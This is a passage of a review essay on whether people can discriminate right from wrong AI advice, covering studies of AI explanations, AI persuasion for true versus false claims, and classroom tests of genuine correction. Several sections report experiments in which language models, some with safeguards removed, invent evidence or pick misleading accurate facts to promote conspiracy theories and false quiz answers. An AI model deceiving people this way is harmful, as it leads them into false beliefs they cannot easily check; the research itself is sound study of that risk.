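Researchers have not settled on one way to report these results. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of the measures, accepting correct advice after starting out wrong counts as "appropriate reliance" under one scheme, "correct AI reliance" under another and "beneficial over-reliance" under a third.

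Berger and colleagues combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on subjects such as skin cancer, faked videos and news headlines. When the AI disagreed with people, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong. These rates give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, so people discriminated poorly and mostly stuck to their first answers. The researchers also calculated how often a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, would side with the AI if asked to settle each disagreement. The result was 71% of the time when the AI was right and 53% when it was wrong, which gives a d′ of about 0.48. So people who saw the advice and could weigh it against their own answer told right advice from wrong no better than someone who just answered the question.

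Four of the datasets also included explanations, in 16 conditions with 1,423 people. Berger and colleagues found no clear pattern in how explanations affected discrimination or the readiness to yield. However, in 15 of the 16 conditions the original experimenters had not recorded a first answer from the people who got the advice, so Berger and colleagues had to estimate how many switched by comparing them with a separate group who answered without AI.

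### Asking before the advice, after the answer and after the explanation

Even a full count of switches doesn't show what the explanation contributed, because the AI's answer alone may have made someone switch. Researchers can separate the two effects by asking for each person's judgment three times: before any advice, after the AI's answer, and after its explanation.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used this staged design with 27 master's students. The students solved visual puzzles by working out the rule behind a grid of shapes and choosing the missing picture. They gave an answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then saw an AI's answer, and finally an explanation, which was either a few lines of text or a heatmap of the parts of the pictures that had most affected the AI's answer. The researchers had told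 them the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past.

| | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before any advice | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made the students more accurate without making them more confident, and the explanation then raised only their confidence. If Cohen and colleagues had asked the students only at the beginning and the end, the explanation would have appeared to raise accuracy by about 12 points.

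Accuracy could have stayed flat in the last stage because helpful and harmful changes cancelled out. To check, the researchers separated the puzzles by whether the AI was right. After the explanation, the students' accuracy went from 64.8% to 62.0% on puzzles the AI got right and stayed at 33.7% on those it got wrong. So the explanations don't seem to have improved accuracy on one group of puzzles while harming it on the other. But with 27 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction, and the researchers had not calculated beforehand how many people they would need.

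Students were less likely to adopt the AI's answer when they were more confident in their own. When the two answers differed, students switched to the AI's 81.8% of the time if they had given the lowest confidence rating, and 35.9% if they had given the highest. Switching less when confident is sensible only if their confident answers were more often right.

The design has a weakness of its own, because every student saw the explanation last and no group got a third look at the puzzle without one. Some of the extra confidence may have come from more time to think, or from giving the same answer again. People may also cling to a first answer more after stating it than they would if nobody had asked.

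### More following without better discrimination

Other experiments have used many more people but did not ask them for a first answer, so the results can show how often people followed right and wrong predictions, but not how many people changed their answers.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had 320 people predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also saw its explanation in neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive language. The explanations didn't reliably change people's accuracy. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none, but persuasive language didn't increase this further. Those who read the extremely persuasive version took longer to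 decide and seemed to follow the AI somewhat less than those who read the neutral one.

The researchers then looked at right and wrong predictions separately. People who saw only the predictions followed right ones more often than wrong ones. With explanations, people followed both kinds more often, and the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. This would explain why they followed the AI more without becoming more accurate. Marusich and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it is less secure than their main results. Still, participants learned the right answer after every case, so they had some chance to notice when the explanations misled them.

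In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 participants judged the prices of used cars with advice from an AI, and explanations again didn't help them tell good advice from bad. The researchers also varied whether participants saw only the AI's overall verdict or also its separate verdicts from the photographs and the technical details. They chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed, so agreement was no evidence that the AI was right.

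People treated agreement between the separate verdicts as evidence, even though the verdicts all came from the same model and so weren't fully independent. When the verdicts agreed, showing them raised the share of people who followed right advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, but also lowered the share who overrode wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them made almost no difference.

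People who saw both the separate verdicts and the explanations judged 66.9% of prices correctly, compared with 61.8% for those who saw only the overall verdict. By the paper's definition, this counts as more "appropriate reliance". But d′, calculated here from all their decisions, rises only from 0.31 to 0.38, while c falls from −0.31 to −0.56. Most of the change is in how readily people went along with the AI.

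The size of their gain therefore depends on the AI being right most of the time. If the AI had been right only half the time, and people had still followed right advice and overridden wrong advice at the same rates, their accuracy would have been 55.8% with the plain verdict and 56.4% with the extra information. If the AI had been right a quarter of the time, the extra information would have lowered their accuracy from 49.8% to 45.9%.

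### Logic questions, where explanations helped

Cohen and colleagues got a very different result with questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. They divided 80 students into four groups of 20. Each student answered ten questions with help from an AI that was right on six. One group saw only the AI's answer. A second also saw the probability the AI gave to each option, a third an explanation based on a published study guide, and the fourth an explanation by ChatGPT-5.

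| | Followed the AI when it was right | Gave the right answer when the AI was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With ChatGPT-5 explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

With ChatGPT-5's explanations, the students followed more of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. If the explanations had only made them more compliant, they would have corrected fewer wrong answers. The students were also the only group to beat the AI's accuracy of 60%. This is good evidence that explanations can sometimes help people judge an AI's answers.

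Even so, these 20 students corrected the AI's wrong answers less than half the time (38 of 80 chances). The students who saw only the AI's answer did so 22 times. These numbers are small and come from only four questions. Cohen and colleagues also didn't collect first answers in this study, so nobody can tell how many of the right answers were helpful switches and how many the students would have given anyway.

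They had run a similar comparison on the visual puzzles, with 100 students and an AI that was again right on six of ten. Students working alone got 24.6% right. Those with AI help got between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no reliable difference between the kinds of help. Students who read the AI's explanations recovered from only 16.2% of its errors, compared with 37.5% for those who saw its probabilities, but the differences between groups narrowly missed statistical significance.

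### Whether people can check the reasoning

One possible reason for the difference is that the students could check the explanations of the logic questions. An LSAT question is a short written argument, so if an explanation says that an option contradicts the argument, a student can check the text. With a visual puzzle, she has to translate a sentence about rows and shapes back into pictures before she can test it, which Cohen and colleagues suggest takes extra mental effort.

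The explanations also differed in what they covered. For the puzzles, the researchers asked the model for the logic behind its chosen answer. For the LSAT questions, they asked ChatGPT-5 to write a sentence or two about each of the four options, including how the option related to the argument. So when the AI chose wrongly, a student could compare its explanation of that choice with its explanation of the right one. This may have mattered as much as the difference between words and pictures.

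Neither reason is certain, because the two studies differed in several other ways. The text explanations of the puzzles came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model that solved only 10 of the 16 puzzles in the staged experiment and sometimes needed help to count the shapes. ChatGPT-5 may have written better explanations. The expert explanations were also in words and covered the same LSAT questions, yet students who read them did much worse than those who read ChatGPT-5's. So an explanation can be in the same form as the question and still not help much.

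The other experiments fit only loosely with the idea that checking matters. An explanation of a car's price describes how the AI reached its verdict but gives the buyer no independent way to find out what the car is worth. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people verified an AI's answers about documents. Those who got an explanation written by a language model relied on the AI more than those who had only the document, and were worse at detecting its errors. Those who got passages from the document relied on the AI less. They could compare the answer with the passages, whereas the explanation also gave people a conclusion.

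Mathematical reasoning is easier to check than most, but people don't always benefit from seeing it. Zhu and colleagues asked 19 undergraduates whether a model's answers to competition problems were right. The students were correct 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the reasoning. They could apparently solve most of the problems themselves, so seeing the reasoning could add little. The researchers also tested ways of improving the explanations, using language models as raters. Adding outside information, such as contradictions with the model's other attempts at the same problem, helped the raters catch errors, but rewording the explanation didn't.

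Together, the experiments suggest that when an AI is right more often than the people it advises, its answer alone can improve their accuracy a good deal. Adding an explanation often makes them more confident or more willing to follow the AI, but usually doesn't make them much better at telling when it is wrong. Explanations did better in the LSAT study, most likely because they gave students something to test against the question.

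None of these experiments varied only how easily people could check the reasoning. Researchers could do this by giving everyone the same questions and AI answers, and recording each person's own answer first. One group would then get reasons they could check against the text, and the other would get equally fluent reasons they could not check. If checking matters, d′ should be higher in the group that can check, even if both groups are equally ready to yield to the AI.

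## Whether true claims persuade better than false ones

People can do well by following an AI that is usually right, even if they can't judge its reasons. To find out whether truth itself helps persuade people, researchers have to randomly assign the same persuader to argue for the true answer or a false one. The truth advantage is how much more often the persuader succeeds when arguing for the true answer.

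If true claims were much more persuasive than false ones, being persuaded would be good evidence of an earlier error. Suppose half of all listeners start out wrong, and a persuader always argues against a listener's first answer. If he persuades 80% of the listeners who were wrong and 20% of those who were right, a listener who switches has an 80% chance of having been wrong.

True claims might persuade much better than false ones, because they usually have more and better evidence behind them and because people who defend false claims risk contradicting themselves. But they might have no advantage, because a persuader who is free to lie can invent whatever evidence would be most convincing. Few listeners can check a fact in the middle of a conversation, and unlike in a debate, no opponent is there to check it for them.

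### The same theories argued from both sides

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who gave a rating between 25 and 75. They then randomly assigned a language model to argue for or against the theory, and participants rated it again after the conversation. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and only 2% as true, so a model that argued against a theory was nearly always arguing for the truth.

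In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had removed its safeguards and allowed it to invent evidence. Belief in a theory rose by 13.6 points on average when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it, a difference that could be due to chance. In a second experiment, with the ordinary GPT-4o, the rise was 11.9 points and the fall was 12.9. On average, truth had no detectable advantage.

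Very large shifts were better evidence than small ones of which case someone had heard. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. About equal numbers heard each side, so someone who had moved that far was about 70% likely to have heard the case against. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but they found the same pattern in their later experiments. The scale may explain part of it, because the average starting belief was 55, which left participants slightly more room to fall than to rise.

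Participants' impressions of the conversation did little to distinguish the two sides. In the first experiment, they rated the strength of the arguments for conspiracy theories at 4.11 out of 5 and of those against at 3.84. They also thought the AI that argued for the theories had told them more that was new. When Costello and colleagues pooled all four experiments and excluded conversations in which the model did not argue its side, the overall ratings slightly favoured the AI that argued against.

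After the second rating, the researchers told everyone who had heard the case for a theory that the AI had probably misled them, and another AI conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The rebuttal was itself an argument against the theory, so it isn't surprising that belief fell below its original level. It also came within minutes, and people who are misled outside an experiment may never hear one. But in the fourth experiment, when the researchers similarly corrected the AI's false claims for people who had heard the case against their theory, those people's belief in it stayed lower.

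### Persuaders who can't or won't lie

In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, whether it was arguing for a theory or against it. Arguing against a theory still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but arguing for one now raised it by only 4.6. The share of clearly false claims in the arguments for a theory fell from 22.8% in the second experiment to 5.9%.

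Part of this drop came from the model failing to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory once it began to lay out the facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points. When it did argue for the theory, it still achieved only 64% of the effect it had without the instruction. The researchers did not preregister this experiment separately, and they call its results exploratory, but the difference is large.

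Even so, 4.6 points is more than nothing. A persuader can mislead people with accurate facts by choosing suggestive ones and leaving out their context, much as a contestant in the Stick Contest can mislead a judge with a real stick. A listener could therefore check every claim, find them all true and still reach a false conclusion. In the quarter of conversations where the AI's claims were most accurate, Costello and colleagues found that arguing for a theory still raised belief in it by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third.

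In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people talked to one of four newer models, all allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when they argued for a theory and lowered it by 17 to 25 when they argued against it. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to argue for the theories or argued against them instead, and belief fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to convince. So the truth advantage can depend on which company's model someone uses.

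The models that Jones and colleagues used also had more trouble defending false answers. They conceded in 8.0% of the conversations where their assigned answer was false, but in only one of the 1,467 where it was true. Nearly half of the concessions on false answers came from one question, about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day for ten days. To defend the false answer, the model had to argue that the starter reaches half its final size on day 5 rather than day 9, which is hard without contradicting the doubling. GPT-5, which the researchers used in their last experiment, never conceded in 702 conversations, but they had removed the sourdough question by then.

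Human persuaders may find lying harder still. On the final question of that last experiment, the human advisers succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones. GPT-5 succeeded 78% of the time with true answers and 63% with false ones, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers could not establish that the truth advantage was larger for humans than for the model, but it might be, because humans seemed less persuasive when they disbelieved the answer they were defending. Those who argued for a false answer succeeded 43% of the time if they had chosen that answer themselves beforehand, and 26% of the time if they had rejected it.

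The advantage is harder to interpret for a language model. Whenever the model was assigned the answer it would have given if simply asked, that answer was true. Jones and colleagues therefore can't rule out that models argue best for whatever answers their training makes them likely to give. If so, true claims would lose their advantage on any subject where training had led the models to wrong answers.

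### What the listener already knows

Jones and colleagues pooled the first and last conversations from all four experiments, where the persuader's record could not distort the comparison. The models succeeded 81% of the time with true answers and 71% with false ones. Nearly all of this advantage came from people who had been confident in their first answer. The table gives the success rates the researchers' statistical model predicts for two levels of confidence. The last column applies the switching formula to these rates, assuming that half of the first answers were wrong.

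| Confidence in first answer | Persuaded when wrong | Persuaded when right | Chance that a switcher had been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% | 50% |
| 90% | 77% | 60% | 56% |

People who were confidently right were much harder to talk out of their answer than people who were unsure, while people who were confidently wrong were only slightly harder to move. A truth advantage of 17 points raises the chance that someone who switched had been wrong only from 50% to 56%. Confidence was not a sign of knowledge in this group, since participants were wrong on 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence.

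The advantage of true answers also depended on discussion. In the third experiment, some participants discussed the questions with the model and others saw only a hint that named an answer. Over the first four questions, without feedback, the model persuaded participants 81% of the time when arguing for true answers and 48% when arguing for false ones. Hints persuaded them 25% of the time when true and 32% when false. The discussion seems to have shown participants weaknesses in the false answers, since they did not find the true ones more plausible when a hint merely named them. But the comparison was exploratory and used questions on which people felt confident.

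Participants who resisted false answers in those four rounds did not go on to distrust the model. The last question was one that each participant had already answered correctly and with high confidence, 95% on average, and the model argued for the wrong answer. Without feedback, it persuaded 48% of participants if it had been wrong on all four earlier questions and 38% if it had been right on all of them, a difference that could be due to chance. With feedback, the figures were 21% and 67%. Participants who had seen that the model was right four times had learned to rely on it, which led many of them to accept its wrong answer.

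Trust ratings similarly depend on what people already know. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, showed 205 people an AI's answers to 40 questions, each with an explanation, and asked how far they trusted each answer. Thirty of the answers were wrong. In about 65% of cases, participants said they had relied mainly on the explanation, and their average trust was then 4.53 out of 7 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones. When they relied on what they already knew, the averages were 4.47 and 5.76. On easy questions, participants trusted wrong answers much less than right ones (3.69 against 4.98), but on hard questions they trusted wrong answers slightly more (4.72 against 4.52).

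Fan and colleagues measured trust rather than changes of mind, so a participant who rated a wrong answer highly may not have held a different view beforehand. Before showing participants any explanations, they also discarded those that a language model had rated least trustworthy. This may have removed many of the weaker arguments for wrong answers and made the advantage of true claims look smaller than it would otherwise have been.

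A listener who doesn't know the facts can still ask whether a reason, if true, would support the conclusion. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, found that people do this to some extent. Their 589 participants rated how true news headlines were, saw an AI's verdict on each, and could then revise their rating. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict. Deceptive explanations were less credible when they didn't logically support the verdict. This check is useful, but it catches only badly constructed deceptions, because a liar who can invent any fact has little reason to choose one that doesn't support his conclusion.

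### Points moved and people moved

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones. Taken at face value, this suggests that false claims persuade better than true ones. But if participants' first ratings of the headlines were more accurate than guesses, those ratings could move further away from the truth than towards it. Deceptive explanations could then have produced larger changes without being more persuasive.

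The results also depend on whether the answer key is right. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, had reported a larger version of the experiment, with 1,192 people, some of whom rated trivia instead of headlines. One of their example trivia items is "The black box in a plane is black". They list it as true, and they list as deceptive an explanation that the box is bright orange so that people can find it after a crash. Flight recorders are orange, so if the experiment scored this item as printed, a participant who learned the right answer from the explanation was counted as deceived.

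In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, participants took a quiz either alone or with a persuader, which was a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Quiz takers earned money for right answers, and human persuaders earned money when their assigned answer was chosen. Quiz takers chose the answer that Claude argued for 88.6% of the time when it was true and 45.7% when it was false. This gap overstates how much more persuasive the true claims were, because people who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right, so most quiz takers would have chosen the true answer anyway.

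A fairer comparison starts from that 70.2%. The first two columns of the table give the reported changes in accuracy, in percentage points. The last two are calculated from them and show each change as a share of the answers that the persuader could have changed. The researchers did not record first answers, so the calculation assumes that nobody moved away from the answer the persuader argued for.

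| Persuader | Accuracy when arguing for the truth | Accuracy when arguing for a falsehood | Wrong answers put right | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +12.2 | −15.1 | 41% | 22% |
| Paid humans | +7.8 | −7.8 | 26% | 11% |

Claude had a larger effect in points when it argued for false answers, but when it argued for true ones, it changed nearly twice the share of the answers it could have changed. The share is the better measure of whether true claims persuade better, although people may also have held their right answers more firmly than their wrong ones. The points are more useful for judging whether a change of mind was an improvement. Claude argued for each side about equally often, so it produced roughly 15 harmful changes for every 12 helpful ones. Someone it persuaded had about a 45% chance of having been wrong beforehand, compared with 30% for quiz takers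 in general. For someone persuaded by a human, the chance was 50%.

Quiz takers did become warier of Claude over the ten questions. The rate at which they followed its false advice fell by about 1.6 points per question, while the rate for its true advice did not reliably fall. They didn't become warier of the human persuaders, who were less convincing from the start.

### Persuasion when nobody scores the truth

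Researchers can measure how much people's views on political questions change even without an answer key. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did this with several AI models and a range of human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy, discussed it by text with an AI or a person who argued for it, and rated it again. The table shows how much more their agreement rose than that of people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

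| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI (average of the first two experiments) | 13.9 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They had picked the ten positions themselves, been paid to research them for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each human persuader's effect separately in the first two experiments, and none was as persuasive as the AI was on average. Of the people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

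The AI also changed what people did. In a later experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more on average than those who had chatted about something else. Those who had talked to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity gave 7 pence more.

The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as they did. This also cut the number of checkable factual claims in each conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups of persuaders, those who made more checkable claims tended to persuade more.

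In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with how far participants' views moved. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. The researchers did not assign accurate and inaccurate claims at random, so this is weaker evidence than the experiments on conspiracy theories and quiz questions. All the persuaders argued for the same side of each issue, so the results don't show whether arguing the opposite side would have worked as well.

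Most of the change did not last. Five to ten months later, 2,782 of the participants rated the policies again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The fading doesn't show that the original shifts were unjustified, because people forget good reasons as well as bad ones.

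## Tests for a correction when the right answer is not known

Suppose the club's treasurer now accepts that the balance is falling because of the summer lull and not because members are leaving. Nobody can say whether she was right to change her mind until September, when everyone pays. But her colleague can still learn something about why she changed it, for example by asking her about another club's accounts or seeing whether she keeps her new view after hearing the case against it.

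A test for a correction is useful only if people who have recognized an error pass it more often than people who were merely persuaded. A pass is stronger evidence when the ratio of the first pass rate to the second is higher, just as a switch is stronger evidence when s_w/s_r is higher. Researchers have come closest to measuring these pass rates in classrooms.

### Transfer questions

A transfer question raises the same point with different facts, and a person answers it alone after the discussion. She should be able to avoid her earlier mistake if she has understood it, but an answer she only adopted from somebody else won't help her with the new facts.

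Smith, Wood and colleagues (2009), in *Why peer discussion improves student performance on in-class concept questions*, used transfer questions to study peer instruction, in which students answer a multiple-choice question alone, discuss it with their neighbours and then answer it again. Accuracy usually rises, but the students may just be copying whoever seems to know. So 16 times in a genetics course, the researchers followed the second answer with a new question that required the same concept. Students answered it alone, before they had learned the correct answer to the first question.

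Among students who were wrong at first, 77% of those who were right after the discussion got the new question right, compared with 44% of those who were still wrong. Porter, Bailey Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment in two computing courses, with 51 and 45 students (*Peer Instruction*, 2011). The table shows how often students in all three courses got the new question right, grouped by their two answers to the first question. The last column is estimated from the others.

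| | Right both times | Wrong, then right | Wrong both times | Share of switchers who understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetics | 90% | 77% | 44% | 72% |
| Computer architecture | 76% | 68% | 40% | 78% |
| Theory of computation | 62% | 53% | 28% | 74% |

The estimate assumes that some switchers understood the concept and did as well on the new question as students who had been right both times, while the rest only copied and did as well as students who had been wrong both times. In the genetics course, the switchers' pass rate of 77% is about 72% of the way from 44% (wrong both times) to 90% (right both times), so by this estimate about 72% of the switchers understood. Porter and colleagues instead divide the switchers' pass rate by that of the students who were right both times. This gives 85% to 89% for the three courses, but it doesn't account for students who pass without understanding.

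The estimate could be too high or too low. Students who switched may have been more able than those who stayed wrong, and would then have done better on the new question anyway. Some of those who stayed wrong may also have learned something. Smith and colleagues suspect that these students had begun to make sense of the concept but could not apply it until they saw a new question.

For an individual student, failing the transfer question is stronger evidence than passing it. On the same assumptions, a genetics student who switched to the right answer has a 72% chance of having understood. That chance rises to 84% if she then passes the transfer question and falls to 31% if she fails. Passing is weak evidence of understanding because so many students passed without it, some of them no doubt by guessing.

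Copying is a less likely explanation when no student in a group was right at first. On the harder genetics questions, accuracy rose markedly even in these groups. One member may have worked out the answer during the discussion and told the others, but they still had to answer the transfer question alone, and accuracy rose on that too.

### When transfer questions mislead

A student may fail a transfer question because it is harder than the first one. In the two computing courses, even students who had been right both times failed it 24% and 38% of the time, although outside experts had judged the questions equally difficult. Porter and colleagues cite research on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move discs between pegs. In another version with the same structure, the discs stay where they are and change size, and people find it about twice as hard.

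A transfer question can also be too similar to the first question. One of the architecture questions asked how long a program would take to run on four processor cores, and its transfer question asked about two. Every student who had answered the first question correctly both times also got the second one right, but they could have done this by putting a new number into the same formula.

Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, found a way to identify people who had learned only a superficial rule. In their puzzle, Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is not married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried, and if she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her. Most people answer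 that it cannot be determined, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

Swiss students worked on this puzzle alone and then in small groups, and the share who were right rose from 22% to 63%. Each student then answered two new puzzles alone. The correct answer was again "yes" for one but "cannot be determined" for the other, so a student who had only learned to say "yes" would get the second one wrong. Of the 55 students who had been right after the discussion, 31 solved both new puzzles.

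All these transfer questions had known answers, and a transfer question needs one even when the original question has none. The treasurer's colleague could show her another club's accounts from a past year for which records show whether members left. Without such a case, he could find out only whether she applies her new idea consistently, which she could do even if the idea were false.

### Discussion compared with a teacher's explanation

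When a teacher explains an answer, students may accept it because of who is speaking. A follow-up to the genetics study, *Combining Peer Discussion with Instructor Explanation Increases Student Learning* (2011), used transfer questions to measure how much students learn from such explanations. In a course with 150 students, the researchers randomly assigned each question to peer discussion, instructor explanation, or discussion followed by explanation. They measured each student's improvement from the first question to the transfer question as a share of the improvement possible.

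Discussion alone and explanation alone produced similar gains. Combining them produced about twice the gain of explanation alone, both in this course and in a second one with 62 students. The strongest students gained least when they only listened to the instructor. Students could use the explanations on a new question, so the explanations did more than get them to accept an answer.

The researchers think that discussion prepares students to learn from the explanation that follows. That may be true, but adding the two separate gains would also give roughly twice the gain. The combination also took longer, at 4 minutes 42 seconds per question in the larger course, compared with 2 minutes 54 seconds for discussion alone and 1 minute 54 seconds for explanation alone. Unlike in the 2009 study, students in the discussion-only condition heard the right answer, without reasons, before they answered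 the transfer question.

### Following the more confident partner

People may also adopt an answer because the other person seems sure of it. *Why does peer instruction benefit student learning?* (Tullis and Goldstone, 2020) tested this explanation with 208 students and 86 questions in six psychology classes. Students answered each question and rated their confidence from 1 to 10, then did both again after talking to a partner. They changed 28% of their initially wrong answers to right ones, and 5% of their initially right answers to wrong ones. When the partners had disagreed, these figures were 42% and 21%.

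In Tullis and Goldstone's study, discussion with a partner raised students' accuracy from 65% to 72%. Accuracy would have reached only 69% if both partners had always adopted the more confident one's answer. When partners disagreed, their final answers matched the more confident partner's first answer just 58% of the time. Among students who matched in both their own confidence and their partner's, the odds of keeping a right answer were about 4.5 times the odds of keeping a wrong one.

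This rules out the theory that students simply follow whoever is more confident. It doesn't show that they were responding only to good reasons, because they may also have known which classmates usually did well. They also missed many chances to correct a wrong answer, since accuracy would have been 80% if both partners had chosen the right answer whenever one of them started with it.

Another way to test what reasons contribute is to remove them. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier gave large groups a reasoning problem with a counterintuitive answer. The right answer spread when people could discuss the problem, but little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

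The people in these studies had little reason to mislead each other. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation*, discussion seems to improve a group's performance when its members share incentives but disagree. A listener whose adviser wants to win can't assume that her conversation will go as well as the students' did.

### An equally able argument for the other side

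If someone has seen an error in her old answer, a good argument for that answer should not persuade her again, because she knows where it goes wrong. If she changed her mind only because she had heard one side, the other side should persuade her too.

Trouche and colleagues gave people the puzzle about Linda and then showed them an argument for "yes" and an argument for "cannot be determined". Of the 50 people who had started with the wrong answer, 21 switched to the right one. None of the five who had started with the right answer and a sound reason gave it up. Five is a very small sample, but the researchers found the same pattern in two larger experiments, where people read only an argument against their own answer and 106 of 249 gave up the wrong answer, while none of 39 gave up the right one.

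The two arguments need to be equally well made, but experimenters who write both may do a worse job for the side they think is false. To avoid this, Trouche and colleagues used arguments that other participants had given, and in one experiment picked them at random.

The test also works badly when people lack the concepts to judge the arguments. Trouche and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Stanovich and West showed people arguments for both sides of a series of reasoning problems. On most problems, more people moved towards the standard answer than away from it. The exceptions included problems about base rates, which test whether people consider how common something is in general. Experts have argued about the right answers to these problems, so it isn't surprising that the arguments did not settle them for beginners.

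Someone may also resist the opposing argument because her adviser has told her what the other side will say and given her a reply. She may then stand firm whether or not the reply is good. A better test therefore uses an argument that he has not had a chance to answer.

### Naming the mistake

A person who has seen her error should be able to say what it was. The treasurer might say that she took a three-month fall as a sign of lost members without checking previous summers. If her colleague's confidence won her over, she may be able to say only that his explanation made sense.

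In the larger of the two experiments, Trouche and colleagues asked people to justify their final answers to the puzzle about Linda. Of the 65 who had switched to the right answer, 62 gave a correct justification. That is encouraging, but some may have been repeating the argument they had just read for that answer. They also had to explain only why the new answer was right, which is easier than explaining what was wrong with the old one.

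This difference seems to have mattered when the researchers gave ten-year-olds three arithmetic problems. In one of them, a collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. He makes €20, but the tempting answer is €10, because he seems to lose €10 when he buys the stamp back. When at least one child in a group had solved this problem alone, the group adopted the right answer in only 8 of 13 cases, compared with 14 of 15 for the other two problems. Trouche and colleagues suggest that the children who knew the answer was €20 could not explain what was wrong with €10.

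So a person may be right to change her answer even if she can't name her mistake, and someone else can name a mistake he never made. The participant who gave up the right cards might say he was wrong to include the red card because the rule doesn't mention red. His statement would be specific and sincere, but false. Asking for such a statement is still useful because it gives other people something definite to check.

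### Checking one premise

The colleague's explanation of the falling balance depends on a claim about earlier years, and the treasurer can check last summer's statements without his help. If the balance didn't fall then, his explanation loses most of its support, and she should go back to being unsure. If she is still just as convinced after learning this, the claim about earlier years probably wasn't what changed her mind.

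Another experiment by Trouche and colleagues suggests that people can notice when an argument is no longer valid. They changed the question about Linda to ask whether a married person was looking at another married person. The people and their glances were the same, but the answer could no longer be determined. Participants read the same two arguments as before. Only 1 of the 26 people who had started with the right answer changed her mind, although the argument for "yes" had persuaded 21 of 50 when it was valid. Evidently its wording alone had not persuaded them.

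A person who checks one claim in an argument and finds it true may not learn much. Suppose an argument for a false conclusion makes five claims, one of which is false. If she checks one at random, it will be true four times out of five. In an argument whose claims are all true, it would be true every time, so a successful check favours the sound argument by only 1.25 to 1. She will learn more by checking the claim that the conclusion depends on most, and she should choose it herself, because a dishonest adviser will direct her to one that is true.

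Even if she checks everything, she can be misled by what the adviser left out, as people were by accurate arguments for conspiracy theories.

### Judges who never gave a first answer

People can change their answers during a conversation for reasons that have little to do with the argument. The treasurer may like her colleague, or be tired of disagreeing with him. She could also resist a good argument because she is committed to her first answer. To remove these influences, someone could write the argument down and show it to people who have not given an answer or taken part in the conversation.

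If the argument exposes a common error, new judges who read it should make that error less often than people who see only the question. If the treasurer gave in to pressure from her colleague, the written argument should have much less effect on people who don't know him.

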